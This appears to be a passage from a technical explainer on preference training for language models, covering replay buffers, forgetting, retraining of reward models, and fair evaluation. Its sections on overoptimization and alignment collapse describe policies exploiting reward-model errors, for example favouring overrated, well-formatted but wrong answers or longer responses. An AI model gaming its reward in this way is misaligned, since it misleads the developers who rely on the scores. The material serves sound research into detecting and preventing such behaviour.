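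With only two responses, the trajectory balance loss is a quarter of the squared distance between the gap in log-ratios and a target of $(r_1 - r_2)/\beta$, so it resembles IPO with a separate target for each pair. In the wine-stain example, the scores of answers A and D differ by 2.7, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the target gap is 27. When the stored pair came up again after 200 updates, its gap had grown to 20. Trajectory balance would widen the gap to 27 and stop, whereas DPO would keep widening it and IPO with $\tau = 0.1$ would pull it back towards 5.

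### How TBA fills and reads its buffer

For summaries of forum posts, the standard setup had four processors. Three generated responses and one trained the policy:

1. Each generating processor wrote 20 responses to a prompt with its own copy of the policy. A reward model scored them, and the processor stored them with the training step at which it had last received new weights.
2. Every 10 updates, the stored responses moved to the shared buffer, and the generating processors received the latest weights.
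3. For each of the eight prompts in a batch, the trainer chose at random between two rules. With probability $m$, it used responses from the latest transfer. Otherwise it drew from everything stored for that prompt, favouring high rewards.
4. The trainer updated the policy on 20 responses to each prompt.

Even the "recent" responses could be up to 19 updates old. The others could date from the start of the run, since the buffer held 10,000 responses before the first update.

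Bartoldson and colleagues alternate between the two rules because uniform draws may miss rare good responses, while drawing only high-reward ones can make the policy's output less varied. With a learned reward, drawing by score can also favor answers that the reward model overrates. If a plain softmax of the scores set the probabilities for the eight wine-stain answers, the overrated answer E would make up 36% of the draws, compared with 12.5% under uniform drawing. This wouldn't change the loss's target log-ratio, but more of the updates would use the reward model's mistaken score.

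### Fast training on summaries

The summarization experiment copied the design of Noukhovitch and colleagues, with the same "gold" reward model as the judge. With a 410-million-parameter Pythia policy, TBA and PPO both reached a win rate of 86%, compared with 85% for online DPO and 82% for RLOO. All four policies had drifted about equally far from the reference model. On the same number of processors, TBA trained about five times as fast as asynchronous online DPO. At 2.8 billion parameters, it was 3.8 times as fast.

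The win rate and the speedup come from different runs. The run with the 86% win rate had 625 updates and two generating processors, while the speed comparison used runs of 256 and 425 updates with three generating processors. The scores for the other methods come from the earlier paper, so the software differs too. This may have put TBA at a disadvantage, because it ran at full 32-bit precision without the acceleration library that the DPO runs used.

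These results don't isolate the effect of replay, because TBA did more than add a buffer. It also changed the loss, used three of four processors for generation (asynchronous DPO used one), and trained on 20 responses per prompt (methods such as RLOO typically use about four). The experiment does show that a policy can learn from many old responses and still match on-policy methods on a learned reward. Noukhovitch and colleagues had found that PPO and RLOO lost much of their advantage as the responses they trained on got older, so the choice of loss probably matters a great deal.

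Bartoldson and colleagues also varied the share of prompts that used recent responses. A share of 40% gave a win rate of 67%, 50% gave 82% and 60% gave 80%. They conclude that old responses do little harm as long as the batch has enough recent ones. But lowering the share makes the batch both older and richer in high-reward responses, so either change could explain the drop at 40%. The drop is also oddly large for such a small change in the mixture, and with no margins of error it could reflect one bad run. The sweep has no run at 100%, which would have come closest to a test without replay.

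The same system needed fresher data on school mathematics with checked answers, where the team used recent responses for 95% of prompts and transferred weights every two updates. Old responses are therefore not automatically safer to use with checked answers than with a learned reward.

### A buffer without a reward model

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Augmented Preference Optimization*, combined a buffer with DPO-style losses but used no learned reward model. Their method, SAPO, needs only prompts and good responses, which came from a set of 7,600 multi-turn conversations. Each step works as follows:

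1. Take a batch of prompts with their good responses.
2. Cut a segment of 256 tokens from a random place in each response. A second model, whose weights are a running average of the policy's, writes a replacement, and the original ending follows it.
3. Store the original as the chosen response and the altered version as the rejected one. The buffer holds 2,000 pairs, and new pairs replace the oldest.
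4. Draw a batch from the buffer and update the policy.

The more often a pair has been used in training, the less likely it is to be drawn next. This evens out reuse, which varies widely when pairs are drawn uniformly.

SAPO assumes that the original response is always better than the altered one, which is a safe assumption early in training but less so as the model improves. The buffer also refreshes only the rejected responses, so the policy never learns from a good answer of its own.

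Most of the staleness probably comes from the buffer. The averaged model moves halfway to the current policy every two updates, so it is only a few updates behind, while a stored pair stays in the buffer for about a quarter of a pass through the dataset.

The table compares SAPO with ordinary offline training on the dataset's own pairs. ORPO is a loss that combines imitation with a comparison and needs no reference model. IFEval measures the percentage of checkable instructions that a model follows. MT-Bench scores are GPT-4 grades out of 10 for two-turn conversations, and the AlpacaEval 2.0 figures are length-controlled win rates in percent.

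| Model and loss | IFEval, offline | IFEval, SAPO | MT-Bench, offline | MT-Bench, SAPO | AlpacaEval, offline | AlpacaEval, SAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 45.5 | 48.3 | 7.04 | 7.38 | 8.9 | 9.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, ORPO | 49.7 | 50.4 | 7.37 | 7.45 | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 35.3 | 44.6 | 7.18 | 7.38 | 5.4 | 11.2 |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 57.8 | 57.6 | 7.17 | 7.15 | 13.6 | 15.6 |

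SAPO clearly helped with DPO but made little difference with ORPO. When Mistral was trained with DPO, SAPO brought large gains, but the model's answers were also about a third as long as the offline model's. SAPO also trained for four passes over the data, compared with three for the offline DPO runs.

SPIN, an earlier self-play method, generates all its rejected responses before each round. SAPO scored higher than SPIN on IFEval and MT-Bench in all four settings, but lower on AlpacaEval with both Llama models. Yin and colleagues consider MT-Bench the better test for their models because the training data consist of multi-turn conversations.

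One ablation comes close to testing the buffer. With Llama 3 and ORPO, the team removed the buffer and let the current policy write the replacement segments:

| Training | Open LLM Leaderboard | IFEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy, no buffer | 66.0 | 36.7 | 7.49 |
| Buffer and averaged generator | 67.4 | 50.4 | 7.45 |

The leaderboard figure is an average over six question-answering and reasoning tests. The ablation changes the buffer and the generator together, so it doesn't show which one raised the IFEval score. The buffer is the more likely cause because the averaged generator stays so close to the policy. The on-policy run also scored 13 points below ordinary offline ORPO on IFEval, which suggests it became unstable, as Yin and colleagues suspect. On MT-Bench, their preferred measure, the on-policy run did slightly better.

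In another ablation, generating four rejected responses per prompt instead of one lowered the IFEval score from 50.4% to 47.5%, and the team suspects overfitting. But if the buffer still held 2,000 pairs, each pair would have left four times as soon, so the test would have changed the age of the data as well as the number of rejected responses.

SAPO's results also add to the mixed evidence on resetting the reference model. With DPO on Llama 3, a frozen reference gave 44.3% on IFEval, periodically resetting it to the current policy gave 47.1%, and periodically resetting it to the averaged model gave 48.3%. A moving reference is less risky here than in most online runs because there is no reward model for the policy to exploit.

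*Sample-efficient LLM Optimization with Reset Replay* (2025) is closer to ordinary iterative DPO. It describes three rounds of training in which a reward model labels new pairs from the latest policy. However, the policy is a mathematics model, and according to the paper, earlier methods used different data and reward models, which makes a fair comparison difficult.

### Old pairs help a reward model more than a policy

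A buffer can also store comparisons for training the reward model. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), each new batch of comparisons enters a first-in, first-out buffer, and the reward model trains on random draws from it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, tested both uses of the buffer on the same tasks. They trained pairs of small Qwen models in which each model contributes part of an answer. In one version, they used the buffer to train a reward model, which then scored fresh responses from the policies. In the other, they trained the policies directly on the buffer with a multi-agent form of DPO.

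The team compared three ways of using 80 preference pairs. The first collected all the pairs before training and kept the best 16. The second collected 20 pairs in each of four rounds and added the best four to the buffer each time. The third also used all rounds but gave older ones less weight. The table gives scores in percent, averaged over five runs.

| What the buffer trains | Pairs in the buffer | Summaries | Code | Function calls | Travel plans |
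|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Collected before training | 70.9 | 46.4 | 7.5 | 63.6 |
| Reward model | All rounds | 76.0 | 59.7 | 14.8 | 69.8 |
| Reward model | All rounds, older ones weighted less | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| Policies, with DPO | Collected before training | 87.1 | 23.0 | 3.1 | 46.8 |
| Policies, with DPO | All rounds | 88.7 | 58.5 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Policies, with DPO | All rounds, older ones weighted less | 92.9 | 58.8 | 15.6 | 41.5 |

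Adding new preference pairs during training helped in every case except DPO on travel planning. Giving older rounds less weight clearly helped the reward model on summaries and function calls, but for DPO it made a difference only on summaries. This weighting method had an advantage in the comparison because the team tuned its decay rate. Some test sets were also tiny, with 16 coding problems and 22 travel requests.

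The best decay rates differed between the reward-model and DPO versions. The team multiplied a pair's weight by a factor $\lambda$ for each round of age, using 0.8 for the reward model and 0.2 for DPO. After four rounds with equal numbers of pairs, the latest round would supply 34% of the data at $\lambda = 0.8$ and 80% at $\lambda = 0.2$. In a wider sweep, the best $\lambda$ for the reward model was above 0.5 on all four tasks, while for DPO it was between 0 and 0.2 on most. Liu and colleagues suggest that a reward model needs varied examples to learn what distinguishes good answers, whereas DPO benefits from a high proportion of good ones.

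They also trained only on pairs from a fixed number of rounds earlier. On code and function calls, both versions got worse as the pairs got older. On summaries, age made no clear difference, probably because the policies learned the task quickly and even the early pairs were good. On travel planning, older pairs improved DPO. Its policies had collapsed partway through training, so their early answers were better than their later ones. DPO's best travel score, 46.8%, was well below the 66.2% the models scored before training.

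These ablations isolate the effect of the buffer better than the TBA and SAPO results do, because only the choice and weighting of the stored pairs change. However, fixed scoring rules replaced human judgment throughout. For summaries, the rules reward transition words and a certain ratio between the lengths of the two models' texts, so a score of 92.9% doesn't mean that readers would like the result. The rules also selected the best pairs for the buffer, which a developer with only human judgments couldn't do as precisely.

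### Bringing back lost skills

Replay can also prevent forgetting, in which a model loses old skills while it learns new ones. In the early rounds of Llama 2's preference training, the model wrote several responses to each prompt, a reward model picked the best one, and the next version learned to imitate it. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that some capabilities declined when the samples came only from the latest round. In later rounds, Meta also included the top samples from all earlier ones.

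In effect, Meta added a buffer with no age limit that kept only high-scoring responses. It did so to fix a problem during development, so we can't tell from this change how much of any recovery came from the old samples. For Llama 3, Meta drew 10 to 30 responses per prompt from a recent chat model, sometimes choosing the checkpoint that performed best at a particular skill (*The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). Such a checkpoint can supply new examples of a skill that the latest model has partly lost.

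Another early attempt, *Stabilizing RLHF through Advantage Model and Selective Rehearsal* (2023), reports that combining rehearsal of selected examples with a new model for computing the training signal made training more stable and raised win rates.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, measured forgetting by training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO on six preference datasets, one after another. The datasets covered helpfulness, harmlessness, instruction following and truthfulness. A language model graded the answers on each task right after training on that task and again at the end of the sequence. The second column gives the average change in grade between those two points for the first five tasks.

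| Training | Change on earlier tasks | Average score at the end |
|---|---|---|
| New pairs only | −9.2 | 39.7 |
| New pairs and replayed old pairs | −6.7 | 49.1 |
| The full LifeAlign method | +1.3 | 57.4 |
| All six datasets at once | not applicable | 57.0 |

Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of replay fairly well. Replaying old pairs raised the final score by 9 points but prevented only about a quarter of the forgetting on this measure. Replay looked more effective on measures of word overlap with reference answers. The stored pairs came from existing datasets, so the experiment provides little evidence about a buffer of the policy's own responses. It also used no learned reward model.

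LifeAlign adds two changes to replay. One weakens the part of each weight update that conflicts with earlier updates, halving it in the main experiments. The other multiplies the DPO loss by $(1-\sigma)^2$, where $\sigma$ is the probability that the policy's log-ratios assign to the correct verdict. This reduces the effect of pairs the policy has already learned. For the wine-stain pair with a gap of 20, the gradient weight would fall from 0.12 under DPO to 0.005. Adding only the new loss to replay reduced the decline on earlier tasks from 7.0 to 4.5 points, which suggests that repeated updates from learned pairs cause some of the decline.

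Forgetting also occurs when the prompts never change. Shen, Milani and colleagues studied this in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), using logic puzzles, mathematics and coding, all with checked answers. For each problem, they measured the gap between the policy's best success rate so far and its current one. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model had an average gap of 17.5 points at the end of ordinary GRPO training on mathematics, even though its overall accuracy had improved.

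The remedy stores correct answers from earlier in the run and adds a small imitation term to the GRPO loss to keep those answers likely. Since the old answers enter only through this term, they need no importance weights. Sampling favours problems that the policy rarely solved when it last tried them, and a waiting period prevents the same problems from being drawn repeatedly. For the 8-billion-parameter model, replay cut the gap from 17.5 to 4.5 points and raised accuracy from 34.4% to 41.3%. The gap shrank in seven of eight combinations of model and task. The exception was a set of arithmetic puzzles on which ordinary training had stalled early, so the model had little to forget. Replay raised accuracy there from 31.8% to 58.6%.

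These pairs of runs isolate the effect of replay well, although the replay runs also processed extra data at each update. Replay's benefit came from more than staying close to the starting model. On mathematics, a KL penalty also reduced forgetting but held back learning more than replay did. At high learning rates, training with replay stayed stable, while ordinary training collapsed and the KL penalty didn't reliably prevent this.

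Shen and colleagues also trained models to imitate the correct answers from a GRPO run, either in their original order or shuffled. Shuffling reduced forgetting in all six settings. Tang and colleagues found that shuffling made results worse with a contrastive loss but not with imitation. Old responses may therefore be safer in an imitation term than in a DPO loss, though neither group tested this with a replay buffer and a learned reward.

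The model can also generate the old examples itself. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a 2-million-parameter model learned four simple digit tasks in sequence, and adding examples it had generated eliminated forgetting.

A learned reward makes it harder to choose which responses to replay. A checker confirms that a stored answer is correct, but a reward model may give a bad answer a high score, as with answer E. An imitation term would then keep training the policy toward that answer even after the policy had stopped producing it. A developer who wants to protect old skills could start by replaying responses that people have already judged good, and add the policy's own high-scoring responses only after checking a sample of them.

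## Keeping the reward model accurate as the policy changes

A reward model's scores are reliable only for responses similar to those in its training comparisons. Online training gradually moves the policy away from those responses while still training it on the reward model's scores for its new ones. Fresh samples keep the training data close to the current policy, but they differ increasingly from the reward model's training comparisons, so its errors grow and the policy can learn from those errors.

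### How a small error grows

In the wine-stain example, the reward model gives 2.4 to answer E, which is well formatted but contains a mistake, and 2.1 to answer A, which is correct. Their true scores are 1.1 and 2.0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the exact solution to the training objective multiplies the odds of E against A by $e^{3}$, or about 20. With the true scores, it would divide those odds by $e^{9}$, or about 8,100. Later batches contain more answers like E, so more training pairs favour the same fault. This process probably caused the growing response length in the runs by Lanchantin and colleagues.

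Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, distinguish several kinds of reward model error, two of which matter most here. The first behaves like random noise, so the highest-scoring response in a batch gets part of its score by luck. If this were the only kind of error, raising the learned score would still bring some true improvement. The second appears when the policy leaves the reward model's training distribution. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model would learn to reward length and would keep rewarding it after extra length stopped helping. Gao and colleagues expect the second kind to be the main reason that true quality eventually falls.

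### The overoptimization curve

Their experiment measured that fall. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human raters and labelled 100,000 pairs. Smaller reward models learned from these labels, and PPO trained a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3 policy against them. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

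where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The score peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$. With the invented values $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.3$, it reaches 1.6 at a KL divergence of 28, drops to 1.1 at 100 and is back to zero at about 207.

Larger reward models had a smaller $b$, which makes the peak higher and later. Training on more comparisons also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did barely better than chance. Quadrupling the number of comparisons gave a clear improvement, but making four passes over the same comparisons was no better than making one.

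Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ the largest KL divergence the developer allows, the achievable improvement grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further drift increases the risk but not the achievable improvement, so the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, $M$. Ignoring constants, increasing the comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would about double the limit and raise the achievable improvement by 40%.

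To test the formula, they used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its labels. The square root of $\log M$ explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gold score. For the smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well, so the results are stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact square root. They selected or reweighted existing responses and didn't train a policy. Gao and colleagues also found that PPO uses far more KL than selection for the same improvement, so a developer can't take a KL limit for PPO directly from the formula.

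### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimize. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC on fixed preference pairs with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 judged the summaries. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell, and the formula from Gao and colleagues fitted this pattern well.

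With a weak penalty, policies often performed best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. IPO was less prone to overoptimization, and the largest policy trained with it, at 6.9 billion parameters, showed little or none. The smallest policies, with 1 billion parameters, began to overoptimize almost immediately.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to a weakness found by Song and colleagues: probability can move to responses outside the data without raising the loss. They add that contradictory judgments of the same two responses can allow this.

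Among policies of the same size, neither the training loss nor the policy's accuracy at ranking pairs predicted its win rate. A developer therefore can't use them to find the turning point and should save several checkpoints from early in the run.

### Freezing the reward model and stopping early

The easiest way to limit overoptimization is to leave the reward model unchanged and stop training before quality falls. Developers can't detect the decline from the learned score, because it almost always keeps improving (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2023). They therefore need an outside measurement, such as regular human comparisons of recent responses.

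A KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping in experiments by Gao and colleagues. It made the gold score level off sooner but didn't improve the score at a given KL divergence. They warn that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. They also found that policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same reward model, reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. A trial with a small policy may therefore give a rough idea of when to stop training a larger one.

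With a frozen reward model, scores in a replay buffer stay comparable and need no updating, but mistaken scores also go uncorrected. An age limit would eventually remove the overrated answer E, but the same reward model would overrate the next answer like it.

### Collecting new labels and retraining

Having people compare recent responses adds those responses to the reward model's training data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic collected new comparisons roughly once a week and retrained both the preference models (their term for reward models) and the policies each time.

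They tested the benefit by training two policies of 52 billion parameters with the same settings but different reward models. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The other learned from a mixture of the same size, split equally among responses from early models, from models that picked the best of several responses, and from policies trained during the weekly updates. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. Dataset size can't explain the result, but the prompts also differed because each run took them from its own comparisons.

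Gao and colleagues estimated how much repeatedly retraining the reward model could help. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a retrained reward model for each round, their formula predicts a final gold score $b\,d \log k$ higher than with a single round. In the numerical example, using four rounds instead of one would raise the score from 1.6 to 3.8. The calculation assumes that every reward model is as robust as the first and that the rounds' distances can be added together. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds.

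Anthropic's final preference model, trained on all the comparisons, matched human judgments on 74% of test pairs from early models, 70% of those from the best-of-several models and 67% of those from the online policies. This may be because the differences between responses become harder to judge as the responses improve. If so, later rounds may need more comparisons to reach the same accuracy.

### Updating the scores in a buffer

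After the reward model is retrained, the old scores in a replay buffer are unsafe to mix with new ones, because retraining can shift every score by the same amount. For example, retraining on new comparisons might correct all the errors in the wine-stain scores but also make the new scores 2.1 points higher overall.

| Response | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| E: well formatted, with one confident mistake | 2.4 | 3.2 |
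| A: clear steps in the right order | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| B: correct but padded | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| C: a single vague sentence | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| D: recommends a hot iron | −0.6 | 1.2 |

The old reward model gave E a 57% chance of beating A. The new one gives it 29%, so a stored pair with E as the chosen response no longer matches the reward model's ranking. Suppose the policy's log-ratio for E is 3 higher than for A, and $\beta = 0.1$. If the developer leaves the pair unchanged, DPO keeps raising E relative to A with a gradient weight of 0.43. Reversing the pair makes DPO raise A relative to E instead, with a weight of 0.57.

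The developer should rescore the whole group and form the pairs again, because checking only the direction of stored pairs misses other changes. The pair E against D still has the right direction, but A is now the best response and should replace E in a best-against-worst pair. B and E are now nearly tied, so a minimum score gap would remove a pair of the two. GRPO also needs new advantages. Within this group of five, E's advantage falls from 1.28 to 0.36 and A's rises from 0.98 to 1.26.

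If the developer rescored only C, its new score of 2.4 would be higher than A's old score of 2.1. The version number stored with each score lets the developer catch such comparisons between scores from different versions of the reward model. Pairs that people labelled directly can keep their labels.

Rescoring takes one pass of the reward model over each response and no new generation. In the earlier example of a buffer with 6,400 responses and 64 new ones per step, retraining every 1,000 steps would add 10% to the scoring work. Retraining every ten steps would make the scoring work eleven times what it would be without rescoring, so a smaller buffer would be more practical.

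### Training on all past comparisons

A developer who retrains the reward model can use only the newest comparisons or add them to all the earlier ones. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared these choices over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. Their policy had 410 million parameters, most of their reward models had 70 million, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced human raters. In each round, the latest policy answered 1,000 prompts and the 7-billion-parameter model labelled the pairs of answers. They then trained a new reward model and used PPO to train a policy against it.

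Training on all the comparisons collected so far gave the best results, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of fixed size from all rounds, helped less. All three methods prevented the worst failure of the first round, in which the gold score fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200. Gains shrank after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four.

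These choices differ in both the age and the quantity of their data. By the fourth round, the full history had four times as many comparisons as the latest round alone. Wolf and colleagues attribute the full history's advantage to the amount of data, so the experiment doesn't show that old comparisons are better than an equal number of new ones, though reusing old ones adds no labeling cost.

Combining reward models from different rounds, by averaging either their scores or their weights, did no better overall than using the latest one. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came closer to the results from training on all the data.

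Restarting each round's policy from the supervised fine-tuned model worked most reliably. When each round continued from the previous policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final weights led to steady improvement but couldn't correct the runs that had overoptimized most.

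This is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' prediction that improvements from successive rounds add up. It isn't a clean test of that prediction, though, because every round ran for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty, often well past the peak. Dong and colleagues continued from the previous policy in three rounds of DPO without losing performance, so continuing may be safe if each round stops in time.

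A restarted policy would rarely write the responses that its replay buffer holds from the end of the last round. The shuffled runs by Tang and colleagues had a similar mismatch, because late responses appeared early in them. The developer should therefore empty the buffer but can keep all the comparisons for the reward model. If the policy continues instead, a reward model trained on the full history is probably also safer for rescoring the buffer, because that history includes comparisons of older responses.

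### Alignment collapse

Even regular retraining can leave the policy ahead of the reward model. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a feedback loop:

1. The reward model overrates some kind of response that its training data cover poorly.
2. The policy moves towards those responses, because training can't distinguish an overestimate from real quality.
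3. The developer retrains the reward model on the policy's new responses, which corrects that error.
4. By then the policy has moved on to other responses that the reward model overrates.

They model the loop as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and takes the other's reply into account. The policy moves first by generating the data, and the reward model replies by fitting them. A policy that allowed for this reply would maximise

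$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, \mathcal{I}(x,y)\rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ is the change in the reward model's weights from giving this response slightly more influence in its training, and $\bar g$ is the direction in which changing the weights raises the average score of the policy's responses. The added term, which standard training omits, therefore estimates how training on the response would change later scores. With accurate labels, it tends to be negative for overrated responses and positive for underrated ones. If the labels were biased, the term could reward responses that wrongly raise later scores.

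The exact term takes too much computation for a language model, so Gauthier and colleagues propose approximations under the name foresighted policy optimization (FPO). The simplest adds a multiple of the latest change in a response's score to that score. If retraining has just lowered E's score from 2.4 to 1.9 and raised A's from 2.1 to 2.2, a multiple of 1 gives E a score of 1.4 and A 2.3. The method treats a score that has just fallen as still too high. The version for preference pairs applies the same idea to the gap between two scores.

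The FPO experiments used Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, and a frozen copy of the original model labelled the reward model's training pairs in place of human raters. At each of 500 steps, the policy wrote eight responses to a prompt and learned to imitate the one with the highest corrected score. A 9-billion-parameter Qwen model then compared the policies' answers on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version that relies only on changes in the reward model beat standard training in 54.6% of comparisons. Nearly half were ties, and counting each as half a win reduces the figure to 52.5%. Another version won 63.2%, but it also used the frozen model's preferences to correct the scores of all eight responses, and a developer wouldn't have human judgments of every response. Both results come from single training runs, so the practical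 benefit is still uncertain.

Their most useful evidence about buffers comes from a much simpler experiment, in which the policy chose a point in a ten-dimensional space and a small neural network learned to predict its true value. Five new points entered the network's training buffer at each of 4,000 steps. With standard training, buffers of 1, 50 and 500 points didn't reliably prevent collapse. Even the buffer of 500 covered only the last 100 steps. When the buffer kept the full history, which grew to 20,000 points, the policy came close to the best possible value. A larger network also mostly prevented collapse, even with a buffer of 50.

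This buffer held training data for the reward model, not the policy, and the labels were exact values instead of preferences. The result still agrees with the language-model experiments by Wolf and colleagues, where the full history also worked best. Liu and colleagues found that old pairs were more useful to a reward model than to a policy trained with DPO. A developer can therefore keep comparisons for the reward model indefinitely but remove responses from the policy's buffer much sooner.

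### Drift over repeated rounds of DPO

Policies can also get worse over several rounds when the labeller doesn't change. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, using the previous round's policy as the reference each time. They labelled the new pairs with a fixed reward model and reversed some of the labels at random. They used GPT-4.1 nano to compare the results with those of the supervised fine-tuned model.

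| Reversed labels | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, merged reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.2% | 62.0% | 63.9% | 70.8% |
| 10% | 56.8% | 61.5% | 59.7% | 68.4% |
| 30% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 53.2% | 58.9% |
| 70% | 49.2% | 46.7% | 42.8% | 46.4% |

The win rate rose in every round when the labels were accurate, but fell in the third round when 10% of the labels were reversed. The decline was larger on prompts from another dataset, where the win rate dropped from 57.4% to 51.1%.

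The last column shows their remedy, which averages the weights of all the policies so far and uses the result as the next reference model. A separate training step sets how much each policy counts. Fu and Xue say this helps because the merged reference stops errors from accumulating. But merging added 6.9 points with no reversed labels and 8.7 with 10% reversed, so most of the gain must have another cause. One possible cause is that averaging in earlier policies keeps the reference closer to the starting model.

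Random label errors are easier to overcome than a reward model's usual mistakes. If 10% of labels are reversed at random, the majority still favours the better kind of answer. A reward model that overrates formatting makes the same mistake in every round, and more data of the same kind won't correct it.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of such a consistent bias. They first gave a small Qwen model a mild trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone. In each later cycle, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original. When DPO continued from the latest model, the trait often grew stronger with each cycle, sometimes until it dominated the answers. In one example, sentences had become very short by the fourth cycle.

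When every cycle restarted from the original model, the trait mostly persisted or faded. It grew in only one setting, which combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and it stopped growing after the second cycle. Training the model to imitate its own outputs, without preference pairs, rarely amplified a trait.

This experiment represents a worst case because the labels always favoured the latest model, however extreme the trait became. It isn't surprising that the trait grew under continued training. The effect of restarting is more informative because the labelling rule stayed the same, and it agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that restarts are safer. The continued runs also updated the reference model to the latest checkpoint in every cycle, so they don't show whether a frozen reference model would have been enough to hold the trait back.

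## Checking that the win rate has really improved

The learned reward usually rises whether or not the answers get better, so a developer needs an outside test of an online or replayed run. A fair comparison with an offline run has these steps:

1. Decide before training which resources the two runs will share equally.
2. Start both from the same model with the same loss, and try equally many settings for each.
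3. Train each version with at least three random seeds.
4. Choose checkpoints by their win rate on a separate set of validation prompts.
5. On new prompts, let a judge unrelated to the reward model compare the two versions' answers, with each pair in both orders.
6. Ask people to compare a sample of the same pairs.
7. Test other skills, and report answer length, KL divergence and compute along with the win rate.

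### What to hold equal

The choice of what to hold equal can decide the result. Suppose that generating a batch takes four units of compute and training on it takes one. Three runs would then compare like this:

| Run | Compute for 200 updates | Updates for 1,000 units | Batches generated for 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, each batch used once | 1,000 | 200 | 200 |
| Replay ratio of 4 | 400 | 500 | 125 |
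| Offline, 100 batches generated first | 600 | 600 | 100 |

After 200 updates, the online run has used the most compute. At equal compute, the replayed run makes 2.5 times as many updates as the online run. At equal numbers of generated tokens, replay has an even larger advantage, because its extra training isn't counted.

Comparing methods at equal KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did, shows which one gains more for the same drift from the reference model, regardless of compute. In the PPO runs by Noukhovitch and colleagues, training on fresher responses gave a higher win rate after the same number of updates, but about the same win rate at equal KL divergence.

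Human labels can matter more than any of these. In NVIDIA's experiments, online training beat offline training when the true judge scored the new responses, but lost when a reward model trained on the offline pairs scored them. The runs being compared also need the same prompts, since a run that sees new prompts in every round may improve for that reason alone.

Unequal tuning can also make a method look better than it is. If ten settings are equally good and each score has an independent error of 1.8 points, the best of the ten will look 2.8 points better than it is, on average. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2025) gave several preference losses the same supervised stage and a common $\beta$ setting. This improved two of the losses and made some of the differences between methods secondary.

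### How AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard produce a score

AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 prompts. For each one, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the model's answer with an answer from GPT-4 Turbo and outputs the probability that the model's is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, correct it by fitting a logistic regression to the verdicts:

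$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\ell_{\text{model}} - \ell_{\text{opponent}}}{s} + \psi\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's strength relative to the opponent, $\ell$ is the length of an answer, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt. The coefficients $\phi$ and $\psi$ measure how much length and difficulty affect this model's results. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with the length term set to zero.

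Suppose $\theta = -0.4$, $\phi = 0.8$, and the model's answers are one standard deviation longer than the opponent's. If we ignore difficulty, the raw win rate is $\sigma(-0.4 + 0.61)$, or 55%. Without the length term, it is 40%.

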